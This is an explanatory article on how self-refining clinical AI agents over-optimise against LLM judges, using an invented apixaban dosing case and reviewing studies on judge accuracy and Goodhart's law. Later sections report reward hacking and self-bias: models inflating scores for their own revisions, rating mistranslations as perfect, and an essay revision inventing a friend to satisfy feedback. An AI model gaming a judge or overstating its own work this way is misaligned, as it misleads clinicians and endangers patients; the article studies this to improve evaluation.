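# Over-optimisation against an LLM judge in self-refining clinical agents, and how to detect it

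## How a refinement loop works and how its score can part from the quality of the decision

A refinement loop is a repeated cycle in which a language model drafts an output, a judge grades and criticises the draft, and the model revises it. The judge is usually a language model too, sometimes the same one with a different prompt. Developers have used such loops on program code, dialogue and essays, and now use them on medical text, including answers to health questions. A self-refining agent puts its own drafts through this cycle before returning an output.

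An LLM judge is appealing because physicians have little time, and a model can grade a draft in seconds, as often as anyone likes. But the grade only approximates how good the clinical decision is, and the loop works to raise the grade because it has no other signal. Past some point the grade can keep rising while the decision stays the same or gets worse. This is over-optimisation, which much of the literature calls "reward hacking".

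The generator is the model that writes and revises the output. The judge is the LLM that grades it against a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights. The judge score is the resulting grade. True quality is how good the output is for its purpose, which here means how sound the clinical decision or document is.

### One loop, step by step

In an invented case, a doctor asks an agent to recommend treatment with apixaban, a drug that prevents clots. The patient is 82 years old, weighs 57 kg and has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The official US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis (apixaban's brand name), gives the usual dose for this condition as 5 mg twice daily. The dose drops to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age of 80 or more, weight of 60 kg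 or less, and serum creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets the first two, so the right dose is 2.5 mg twice daily whatever the creatinine result.

The generator's draft recommends 5 mg. That is the usual dose, and wrong for this patient.

Next the judge grades the draft. In *RubricsTree*, a 2026 framework for personal health agents, a model in the role of a senior medical auditor takes one criterion at a time, checks for omissions and invented clinical trends, and gives a 1 or a 0 with a sentence of reasoning. The generator then gets back its draft with a critique, which is the list of criteria and the auditor's reasons. *RubricsTree* has the generator revise the draft by "targeted augmentation", on the grounds that a full rewrite risks losing correct clinical information. This is sensible, but the same instruction will also tend to preserve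 an incorrect line that no criterion flagged.

Suppose the loop runs three times on the apixaban draft, with these (equally invented) scores:

| Draft | What the agent added | Apixaban dose | Judge score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | – | 5 mg twice daily | 5 |
| Revision 1 | Bleeding warnings | 5 mg twice daily | 7 |
| Revision 2 | A monitoring plan | 5 mg twice daily | 8 |
| Revision 3 | A rationale for the choice | 5 mg twice daily | 9 |

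The score has nearly doubled, but the patient would still take twice the recommended dose of a drug whose label warns of serious and potentially fatal bleeding.

A judge can miss this error in two ways. The rubric may reward a clearly stated dose but contain nothing about whether the dose fits the patient. Or the rubric may include the right criterion and the judge may apply it badly, accepting 5 mg because most patients get 5 mg. The second is plausible given the results in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). *Self-Refine* introduced an early and much-copied version of the loop, in which one model generates, critiques and revises. The loop did well on most of the seven tasks tested but barely helped on school-type maths problems, where ChatGPT went from 74.8% solved to 75.0%. In 94% of cases, its feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source could tell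 the model whether the answer was wrong, gains exceeded five percentage points. The numbers have aged, since they come from 2023 models revising single answers to maths problems, but a wrong dose in a fluent recommendation is the same kind of error as a wrong line in a fluent proof.

Finally, the loop needs a stopping rule. Self-Refine stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop, and it returns the last draft. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) criticises round limits because they don't depend on what the generator wrote. Its rule stops the loop once the draft's meaning has barely changed for several rounds and a separate quality score has also stopped improving. The rule includes the quality score because a draft can settle quickly on something bad. In the apixaban case, for example, the dose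 has not changed since the first draft.

A third option is a pass mark. Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops*, used one in a loop for medical questions. They took 900 adversarial prompts, meaning questions written to draw out unsafe answers, and had either DeepSeek R1 or Med-PaLM generate the replies. One evaluator model scored violations of the American Medical Association's ethical principles from 0 to 9. Another assigned a risk level from 1 to 5. The loop ended when both numbers were 2 or lower, or after five rounds. With DeepSeek R1 as generator, 94.2% of prompts reached the pass mark and the violation score fell by 89.1%. (The breakdown by round needs some caution: it places all 900 prompts in a round where they passed, and then lists 52 failures as well.)

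All of those figures come from the two evaluators that guided the revisions. Level 1 on the risk scale is for replies that contain no actionable medical guidance, and the revision plan pushes the generator away from diagnosis and treatment claims, so the generator can improve its risk level by giving less actionable guidance. That may be right when a question is designed to extract something dangerous. But for the 82-year-old, a reply that named no dose would be useless, even though it would score very well on the risk scale.

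A held-out grader, meaning a person or model whose verdicts are used only to check the loop and never fed back into it, can separate a real gain from an inflated one. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on essays that used both human raters and a copy of the judge model that saw each essay without its revision history.

### An answer, a prompt or a model

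The loop described so far revises one answer for one patient at run time and leaves the agent itself unchanged. Loops can also make changes that persist after the case closes.

One of these is the agent's standing prompt, the instructions it reads before every case. A loop that refines this prompt tries different wordings on a batch of cases, averages the judge scores for each, and keeps the wording that scores best. In Reflexion, a related method, an agent writes down what went wrong on one attempt and reads its notes on the next. The survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as reinforcement learning without weight updates. In the apixaban case, a rewritten prompt might include an instruction to always give bleeding warnings and a monitoring plan. Scores would go up for every patient on an anticoagulant, but a patient who needed the lower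 dose would be no more likely to get it.

The other lasting target is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning uses the judge's score as the reward, which makes high-scoring answers more probable. Two clinical projects from 2026 work like this. In *MedUPS* (2026), which concerns uncommon medical cases, an outside model compares each sampled answer with what happened next in the case. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of four criteria: correctness, specificity, grounding in the visible record, and completeness. These are weighted 3, 1, 2 and 1, so the maximum score is 14. An answer that scored zero for correctness and full marks on the rest would still get 8 points. In practice a wrong answer would probably lose marks for completeness too, because the judge grades that against the same reference. The developers fixed the scoring weights in advance and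 did not test others, so nobody knows how much the trained models depend on them.

*CLR-voyance* (2026) concerns decisions about inpatients. Its judge has access to the later part of the patient's record, which the model in training is not given, and writes a separate rubric for each case. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10, with negative weights reserved for unsafe behaviour. This design is more careful than a single overall grade, but the same scoring rule supplies both the training signal and the evaluation score, so a higher evaluation score cannot by itself show that the decisions got better.

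Over-optimisation can occur at all three levels. It needs an imperfect proxy and some pressure on it, and as Pan and colleagues point out, revision supplies the pressure without changing a single parameter. How often it happens and how bad it gets is a separate matter, and there evidence from one level does not automatically carry to another. The conditions differ too much:

- A generator revising an answer may read the judge's criticism word for word. The model that *CLR-voyance* trains never sees the rubric or the reference answer, and learns only from the resulting score.
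- A judge in training can know how the case turned out. A judge at run time cannot, because the case has not turned out yet.
- Revision usually lasts a handful of rounds, whereas training can apply the same scoring rule across a great many cases and updates.
- A bad revision harms one patient's recommendation. A bad prompt or a badly trained model goes on to the next patient, and the one after.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge that picks the best of several finished answers to a prompt, and expressly excluded repeated optimisation and any measurement of training. Picking among finished answers is also different from revising one, though the two are easily confused.

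### Goodhart's law, with a small model

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general principle in 1975, when he remarked about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Stated like that, the law sounds as though any use of a judge score must backfire. It doesn't follow, and a little algebra shows why. Write the judge score as a sum:

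S = Q + E

where Q is true quality and E is the judge's error. Assume that Q and E are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Now let the generator write many drafts and keep one with a high score. How good should anyone expect it to be? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula, which in these terms is:

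expected Q = average Q + (S − average S) × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

The fraction at the end is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. If quality and error vary equally, the share is one half, so a draft that scores two points above average is on average one point better, and grading error accounts for the other point. If the error has four times the variance of quality, the share is one fifth, and a draft with the same score is on average 0.4 of a point better.

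So in this model a high score always overstates the gain, but selecting for a higher score never makes the decision worse on average. This is regressional Goodhart, the mildest of the four variants of Goodhart's law described in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and suggests using Bayes' rule to discount high scores in advance, as the formula above does.

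A judge can be much less accurate at comparing drafts for the same patient than its overall record suggests, because that record can also reflect how well it identifies hard cases. In Landesberg's data, which cover 5,000 general chat prompts, none of them clinical, a GPT-5 judge's scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across all answers but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. At 0.27, the judge's scores account for about 7% of the variance in the reference scores. Picking the answer the judge scored highest out of four captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

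The model's reassuring result also depends on its assumptions, especially the normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) still treats the score as the sum of quality and error, but varies the error's distribution. With normal errors, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers fades, but extremely slowly. With exponential errors and quality confined to a fixed range, quality rises to a plateau however high the score goes. If the error's tail follows a power law and is thicker than that of quality, the correlation among top scorers turns negative, and further selection does harm. A judge that is mostly accurate but occasionally completely fooled would probably produce heavy-tailed errors of this sort. For such errors, the paper's rough guide is to select no less than about the top half of candidates when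 the correlation between score and quality is 0.9. Selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995.

The other assumption is that the error is independent of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error's tail is thickest where quality is worst, and raising the score can then lower expected quality without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies the effects by their strength. A clinical judge could easily violate this assumption, for instance if it scores confident wrong answers higher than hesitant right ones.

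All of this still treats the loop as a sieve, with drafts arriving from somewhere and the high scorers passing through. Revision is different. The generator reads a critique and writes whatever the critique called for, and each change in the score is then a change in quality plus a change in error:

ΔS = ΔQ + ΔE

The variance formula does not limit how much of the rise comes from the second term, because the generator no longer draws at random from a fixed pool of drafts and can change E directly. When the agent adds bleeding warnings to the apixaban recommendation, the judge score rises by two points but the dose stays the same. If the dose is the decision that matters, ΔQ is zero and the entire two-point rise is error.

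This fits Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant, in which intervening on the system breaks the relation between the measure and the goal. They call the purest form metric manipulation, as when a teacher raises grades although the pupils have learned nothing more. When a separate agent does the manipulating because it was given the measure as an incentive, they call it a cobra effect, after the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial subjects who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. They class that under their adversarial variant, in which agents with goals of their own undermine the measure. A generator whose task is to satisfy a rubric arguably fits the cobra story better than the teacher story, but it needs no hidden motive, since following the critique as given is enough to break the relation.

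The extremal variant of Goodhart's law can add to this effect. A measure that tracks quality over the ordinary range may stop doing so at the extremes. If the developers checked their judge only on first drafts, the agreement rates they found may not apply to a third revision, which is longer, better organised and more thoroughly hedged than anything in that sample. Gao and colleagues optimised language models against learned reward models, the forerunners of today's LLM judges, and saw true reward (in their set-up, the score from a larger reference model) first rise and then fall. They thought the extremal variant was mainly responsible.

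*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about training, attributes the problem to compression. A judge reduces many things people care about to one number, so quite different outputs receive the same score, and optimisation drifts towards whichever of them is easiest to produce. For example, adding a paragraph of warnings takes little effort, whereas noticing that a patient's age of 82 and weight of 57 kg together trigger a dose reduction takes correct clinical reasoning and earns nothing if the rubric doesn't cover dose reduction.

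Some of the rise from 5 to 9 may reflect real improvement in the apixaban draft. Bleeding warnings and a monitoring plan belong in a good recommendation, and a physician grading the whole document might well prefer the third revision to the first draft. But the polished rationale may also make a busy doctor less likely to check the dose. The rubric doesn't measure that harm, so the score would still be 9.

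## The case for steering a clinical agent with a strong judge and a good rubric

The apixaban loop could go wrong because nothing in its rubric covered whether the dose suited the patient. People who favour LLM judges would reply that developers should add the missing criterion. If the rubric included the label's dose-reduction rule, a competent judge would fail the first draft and identify the dose in its critique, and the generator would correct it in Revision 1. On this view, over-optimisation results from a vague rubric or a weak judge, and developers should fix those and keep the loop.

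### Physicians cannot grade every draft

The practical part of the case is hard to dispute, because clinician review is slow. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, gives the example of VeriFact, a system that checks statements in hospital summaries against the patient's record. To test it, three clinicians had to label 13,290 statements about 100 patients, which took 1,618 hours, or about 16 hours per patient.

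Each round of a self-refining loop produces a new draft that needs grading. Physicians using the PDSQI-9, a validated instrument for grading AI-written summaries of patient records, needed about 10 minutes per summary. At that rate, a first draft and three revisions would take 40 minutes of physician time for one patient. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested an LLM judge on the same instrument. The judge took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per summary, so it could grade all four drafts in a minute and a half. Few hospitals could afford to have a physician grade every draft, so the realistic alternative to a model's critique is usually no critique.

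Clinicians can still contribute their knowledge through the rubric. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote rubrics for individual patient encounters, averaging 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric (about $29.50 at $100 an hour). A model then applied each rubric to 70 notes, ten from each of seven versions of a documentation agent.

### Systems that already revise against a critique

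The most direct clinical test of rubric-guided revision comes from Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*. They took 254 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations, each with its own grading criteria written by physicians. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered each question. A larger one, Llama-3.3-70B, compared the answer with a rubric and wrote an edit plan, which might call for a warning about a drug interaction. The small model then carried out the plan and was told to change nothing else. The process ran once per answer and changed only that answer.

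A model also wrote the rubric. For each question, a set of agents searches authoritative medical sources, breaks the results into single facts (including contraindications and warning signs), works out what the user needs, drafts criteria, and checks the draft for gaps. For the apixaban question, such a search would quite likely turn up the dose-reduction rule, since it is on the label. Chen and colleagues compared this rubric with three other kinds of guidance:

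| What guided the revision | Physicians' requirements covered | Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique without a rubric | – | 59.0% | 64.4% | 5.5 |
| Rubric written by GPT-4o in one step | 40.8% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 6.7 |
| Rubric built from retrieved evidence | 50.2% | 59.0% | 68.2% | 9.2 |
| The physicians' own rubric | All | 58.9% | 74.1% | 15.2 |

An external LLM judge produced these scores by applying the physicians' criteria. The reported 9.2% gain (strictly, 9.2 percentage points) was therefore measured with a different model and rubric from those that steered the revision. That makes it much better evidence than Ghafoor and colleagues had for their safety loop, where the evaluators that guided the revisions also supplied the scores. The gain also grows with rubric quality, as it should if this view is correct.

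The physicians' rubric probably looks better than it should, because the same criteria guided the revision and then scored it. Only 29% of the requirements in the retrieved-evidence rubrics matched any of the physicians' criteria. Some of the others may be sensible points the physicians left out, but the editor had to work on them either way. No clinician graded the revised answers.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a rubric helps a judge notice a single clinical error. GPT-4.1 made one change to a good answer, such as removing a contraindication or altering how urgently the patient should seek care. Without a rubric, the judge (also GPT-4.1) preferred the original in 18.5% of pairs and called 78.7% a tie. With the retrieved-evidence rubric, it preferred the original in 38.2% and called the rest ties. The rubric roughly doubled the detection rate, but most of the planted errors still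 made no difference to the verdict.

Rubrics can guide a model's training as well as the revision of its answers. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condenses part of HealthBench's criteria into 29 general ones, and a model selects the ones relevant to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, an answer gains a point for each desirable criterion it meets and loses a point for each undesirable one. Yang and colleagues report that this improved the trained models. To avoid circularity, they had GPT-4.1 grade the models on criteria that human experts had written case by case. They used HealthBench and CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with its own rubrics. CSEDB is the more convincing test because the 29 training criteria come from HealthBench's.

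Radiotherapy planning provides the gain that depends least on anyone's opinion. *TextGrad* (2024) is a general method for improving text, code or settings through a model's written feedback. A radiotherapy plan has to deliver the prescribed dose to the tumour while sparing the organs around it. Planners set importance weights for the target, the bladder, the rectum, the femoral heads and the rest of the body, and a numerical optimiser turns these weights into a plan. *TextGrad* uses GPT-4o to compare the plan with the clinical goals, then changes the weights in response. In one example, dose was spilling outside the target, so GPT-4o recommended a higher target weight. That change left the bladder and rectum less protected, so the next round raised their weights slightly.

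For five patients with prostate cancer, the resulting plans gave the target a higher average dose than the plans clinicians had used, and lower average doses to the bladder and rectum. The D95, the minimum dose that 95% of the target receives, exactly matched the prescription. These metrics are computed from the dose, not judged by a language model, but they are close to the goals GPT-4o was steering towards. No oncologist rated the plans, and *TextGrad* leaves clinical assessment to later work.

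*TextGrad* also revised GPT-4o's answers to hard multiple-choice questions. After three rounds of critique from a model that could not see the answer key, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 55.0% on graduate-level science and from 91.2% to 95.1% on college physics. This is a better result than Self-Refine had on maths, and it shows that critique can improve correctness without access to the right answer. However, the final answer was a majority vote over all the versions, so voting may explain some of the gain.

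NHS England's data science team uses a loop to write synthetic hospital records, which let developers build and test software without real patients' data. Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, describe a validator model that rewrites unrealistic parts of a patient's hospital stay. A validator then corrects notes that omit or alter details of the events, and this step can be repeated on its own output. The team reports no comparison of the notes before and after validation, so it is unclear whether validation improves them. During development, LLM judges scored the notes for fluency, groundedness and relevance. Clinicians found excessive length, unrealistic structure and missing checks for red-flag symptoms, which the team addressed by changing the prompts and the pipeline.

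Clinicians did not measure how much revision had helped in any of these projects, which is normal for the field. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 223 studies in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* and concluded that research is still largely confined to benchmarks and controlled settings.

### How closely judges agree with clinicians

However, clinicians have graded many of the same outputs as LLM judges, and the agreement between them is impressive. None of the judges in the studies below was steering a refinement loop.

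Croxford and colleagues used summaries of real patient records from the University of Wisconsin's hospitals. Seven physicians scored the summaries on the PDSQI-9, which covers nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, nearly all of them on a five-point scale. The team kept 40 of the 200 summaries for testing and compared the physicians' median scores with the medians from seven runs of each LLM judge. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples in its prompt, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854).

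An intraclass correlation measures how far differences in scores reflect differences between the things rated, as opposed to disagreement between raters. The version used here is:

ICC(3,k) = (B − W) / B

B is the variation between the rated items, expressed as a mean square from analysis of variance. W is the variation that remains after subtracting each item's average and each rater's average. If the raters rank and space the items identically, W is zero and the correlation is 1. Because the formula removes each rater's average, a judge that always scored one point too high would not lower the correlation. This matters a little because o3-mini's scores typically matched the physicians' or exceeded them by a point.

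The k in the formula means that 0.818 describes the raters' pooled scores. If the raters are the two sets of medians, the equivalent for either set alone is about 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha, a stricter measure that does penalise a constant difference, was 0.677.

Croxford and colleagues also replaced individual physicians on the panel with the judge, and the panel's overall agreement did not change significantly. This suggests that the judge differs from the physicians about as much as they differ from one another, though 40 summaries are too few to prove that the judge and a physician are interchangeable.

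The same study shows why the case depends on a strong judge. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored only 0.332, and 0.560 after training on the physicians' scores. On one summary, GPT-4o gave full marks for synthesis and praised the grouping of medical themes, although the physicians' median was 2 out of 5. o3-mini also gave a 2, with the explanation that the summary only loosely grouped its facts and did not prioritise the acute problem for the emergency physician who would read it. o3-mini dates from January 2025, and a supporter of this view would expect newer models to do even better.

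The rubric matters as well. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4o graded medical answers on a scale from 0 to 3. Its average error against a clinician's grades was 1.20 with a basic prompt, 0.94 once the prompt included graded examples, and 0.62 with detailed scoring guidelines. (There were 94 sets of answers and a single reviewer, so the exact values deserve little weight.)

A loop also needs a judge that can tell an acceptable answer from an unacceptable one. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested whether a judge could do this on 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients and a virtual assistant at the Mayo Clinic. Two physicians independently classified every exchange by whether the question fell within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had handled it properly, then settled their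 disagreements. The judge received a decision tree based on the physicians' rubric, worked examples and approved clinical guidance. The team had refined the prompt on 132 simulated questions and then left it unchanged.

The judge chose the same one of four categories as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, because most exchanges fell into one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

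κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A judge that assigned the same proportions of labels at random would have agreed with the physicians about 53% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.931 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531), or about 0.85, which means the judge achieved about 85% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

For a loop, the figures on wrong answers are more useful. The physicians found 357 wrong answers, and the judge accepted 35 of them, a false-positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts) of 9.8%. If that rate held inside a loop, the judge would send back about nine in ten wrong answers for revision. It also rejected 50 of the 928 correct answers. Overall it accepted 71.1% of answers when 72.2% were correct, so it was slightly too strict, with a judge–truth gap (the share accepted minus the share correct) of −1.2 percentage points. The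 result is more striking because the assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a judge might be expected to be lenient with its own model's work.

Shah and colleagues studied whether model-written rubrics rank notes the way clinicians' rubrics do. Each of the 823 encounters, 736 of them real, had two rubrics written by different clinicians and one written by OpenAI's o3. The clinicians also picked the best and worst of several notes for each encounter. A clinician's rubric was accepted as valid only if an LLM scorer using it placed that clinician's best note above the worst in all three runs. The median gap between the best and worst notes' scores was 82.9% on the accepted rubrics, though the validity test guaranteed some gap.

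The comparison used Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of notes and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.45 means that two rankings of ten notes agree on about 72.5% of the 45 pairs. For the first four versions of the documentation agent, two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other better (0.47 to 0.57) than a clinician's rubric agreed with o3's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, agreement with o3 was as good as agreement between clinicians or better (0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians).

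Shah and colleagues attribute the change partly to ceiling compression (most notes now scored so well that they became harder to rank) and partly to improvement in the model's rubrics. The second explanation is doubtful, because o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the rubrics stayed the same when the notes changed between versions. Also, about two-thirds of the shift came from a fall in agreement between clinicians.

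The study still helps the case, because rankings of these notes from a rubric that cost two cents agreed with those from a clinician's rubric about as well as rankings from a second clinician's rubric did. The same LLM scorer applied all the rubrics, so the study mainly compares ways of writing criteria, rather than a judge with a physician. It also covers only how faithfully a note records the encounter, not clinical decisions. Canvas Medical, which makes the documentation agent, funded the work.

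Models agree less with clinicians when a criterion requires more interpretation. In another study that Genovese and colleagues review, five open models graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, they matched the clinicians' label 97.6% of the time for consistency with scientific consensus, 68.2% for missing content and 48.6% for empathy. The 97.6% figure is inflated because very few answers fell into the severe categories. The pattern still suggests that rubrics should use criteria a reader can check against the text, such as whether the dose matches the patient's age and weight.

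### What further rounds should do

The view's best answer to Goodhart's law is that a generator can exploit the judge's error only where the rubric leaves the judge room to err. If the criterion is "recommends 2.5 mg twice daily because the patient is over 80 and weighs under 60 kg", the easiest way to satisfy it is to recommend the right dose. If the criteria are this specific and the judge applies them reliably, most of each rise in the score should be real improvement.

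If this view is right, then with a good enough judge and rubric, a second and third round of revision should also raise true quality, until there is little left to correct. Chen and colleagues measured only one round. A held-out grader's scores should rise along with the judge's, and the gap between the judge's scores and true quality should stay about as small as it was at the Mayo Clinic, where no loop was optimising against the judge. Better rubrics and stronger judges should make the real gains larger. The view is wrong if the judge's scores keep climbing while the held-out scores stay flat or fall, even with a strong judge and a rubric that covers the decision.

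## The case that a model grading its own revisions inflates the grade

The second view holds that revision alone can inflate a grade when the same model writes and grades the revisions, because the model tends to overlook its own errors when grading. This view starts from two 2024 experiments in which one model did both, with no training in between. It would count against the strong-judge view if the judge's scores kept climbing while held-out scores stayed flat or fell, and both experiments came close to this result.

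The Mayo Clinic's judge was slightly too strict with an assistant that ran on the same model, but the assistant never revised anything in response to the judge, so this result is not a counterexample.

### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. A model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style, added an overall score, and suggested changes. The same model, given different instructions, then rewrote the essay. After five rounds, there were six versions of each essay, including the original.

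The experiment also varied how much of the earlier exchange the judge and the author could see. Each saw either the last round or the last three, independently of the other, which made four settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each revised 23 essays in every setting, producing 92 sequences of revisions per model.

Three of the 23 human raters graded each version of an essay against the judge's rubric, and no rater saw two versions from the same sequence. The raters were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. A second copy of the judge, the "offline" judge, also graded each version without the history, and the author never received its scores.

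With GPT-3.5, the in-loop judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revision rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout.

The offline result is the most informative one in the paper because it rules out poor grading ability as the cause of the inflation. With the same rubric, the same model graded these essays offline roughly as people did. The difference was the judge's context. When that context includes an earlier score of 8 and a request for more reflection, the judge may give the revision a 9 because it adds reflection, even if the essay is no better.

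The four settings partly support this. When judge and author saw the same number of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the humans' was obvious, and it was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of history cannot be the whole explanation, because a pair that saw one round each inflated the scores, while a pair that saw one and three showed no significant inflation. Pan and colleagues think a shared history pushes both roles towards the same misreading of the rubric. The result is strange, though, because even the mismatched pairs had the latest round in common, and a test with 23 essays per setting could easily miss a real but smaller gap.

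The results also differed by criterion. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores and the human scores both kept rising only on conventions, which covers grammar. On the other criteria, human scores either levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few. Grammar has right answers, so a complaint about it usually identifies a real mistake. A dose rule is more like grammar than style in this respect, which gives some support to filling clinical rubrics with checkable criteria.

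GPT-4 inflated its scores less. Human scores lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but rose in the later ones. One sample run is a little less reassuring. The original essay was a list of general advice about happiness, and the judge's feedback was to add personal anecdotes. Two versions later, the essay included a lonely semester at college. After more feedback of the same kind, the next version added a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. The judge then gave the essay 10 out of 10 on every criterion.

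None of this was in the original, which was supposed to be a true account of someone's life. The human raters could not have caught it, because each saw only one version and couldn't know whether Lisa existed. Similarly, a critique of a clinical note might ask for a fuller history, and the revision might add a symptom the patient never reported, which would probably impress a physician who read only the note.

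### Ten rounds of translation

The other experiment put a number on the inflation. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, defined a model's self-bias as the average difference between the score it gives its own output and the true score:

Bias = (1/n) × Σ (expected self-score of output i − true score of output i)

In the earlier equation S = Q + E, this is the average of E when the judge grades its own work. A second statistic, distance skewness, tests whether the errors are symmetrical around zero, because a few large overestimates could cancel many small underestimates and leave the average near zero.

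Xu and colleagues ran six models through up to ten rounds of self-refinement on translation, maths problems and writing sentences that included a given list of words. They scored translations on a standard error-counting scale, where a perfect translation scores 0, each minor error loses 1 point, each major error loses 5, and the lowest score is −25. As a proxy for the true score, they mostly used an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human reference. As a check, one graduate student graded 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from each of three models, before any revision and again after the tenth round.

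| Model | Model's own score, first draft and round 10 | Human score, first draft and round 10 | Bias, first draft and round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92, then −0.52 | −15.0, then −15.1 | 8.06, then 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61, then −0.03 | −22.2, then −21.9 | 19.6, then 21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92, then −0.72 | −17.3, then −18.3 | 9.62, then 17.6 |

(Gemini's two first-draft scores imply a bias of about 8.4, so one of the three figures is probably a misprint.)

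By the tenth round, all three models rated their translations as almost perfect, but the human rater still deducted the equivalent of three major errors from GPT-4's translations. GPT-3.5's bias grew least, but only because its initial scores were already so high that they could rise little further. The human check was small, with one rater and 50 sentences per model, although the automatic metric also showed no real improvement.

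A sentence about diabetic mice shows how a judge can arrive at a perfect score. In the reference translation, a researcher reports having four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first draft described four rats that used to be free of diabetes and had since developed it. The draft got the species wrong, turned the age into the number of animals, and reversed the medical finding. The human rater and GPT-4 both scored the draft −11.

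The first revision called the rats "healthy" instead. The human gave it −12 and GPT-4 gave it −10. The second revision called them "non-diabetic" and changed "he clarified" to "he elaborated". The human score was again −11, but GPT-4 now found no errors and gave the sentence 0, even though the rats still had diabetes.

GPT-4 could have translated the sentence better, but its own critique stopped identifying anything to fix. When it instead received feedback from a scoring program that had the reference translation, two revisions produced an almost correct sentence, with a human score of −1. The feedback gave the location, type and severity of each error, but never the correct wording. No such program exists for most clinical decisions, since it needs the right answer in advance.

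Part of the rise in self-scores would have happened even with an impartial judge. Xu and colleagues' loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the version before, which favoured revisions whose scores were too high by chance. If the first draft and all ten revisions were equally good, and the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest of the eleven scores would be, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations of error above the true score. Such noise does occur. In one of Pan and colleagues' sample runs, GPT-3.5 gave an essay 9 for detail and then 7 a round later, although the text had not changed.

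But this ratchet cannot explain all of the inflation. GPT-4's bias was already 8.06 on first drafts, before there was anything to select, and in the essay experiment each revision replaced the last whatever its score. Nor can shared history explain it all, because the translation models saw only the latest round. Each experiment lacks the mechanism that might be enough to explain the other's result, so the two together are more convincing than either alone.

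Revision did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic metric. On the word-list task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that used every required word rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, but the model's own estimate of its progress rose much faster.

### Damage outside the rubric

A loop can also do harm when the judge is right about everything it grades. Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues studied this in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In their essay paper, Pan and colleagues summarise that work as showing that repeated self-refinement, with simulated humans as the audience, made tweets more engaging but also more toxic. This could happen even if the judge estimated engagement perfectly, because the objective did not include toxicity.

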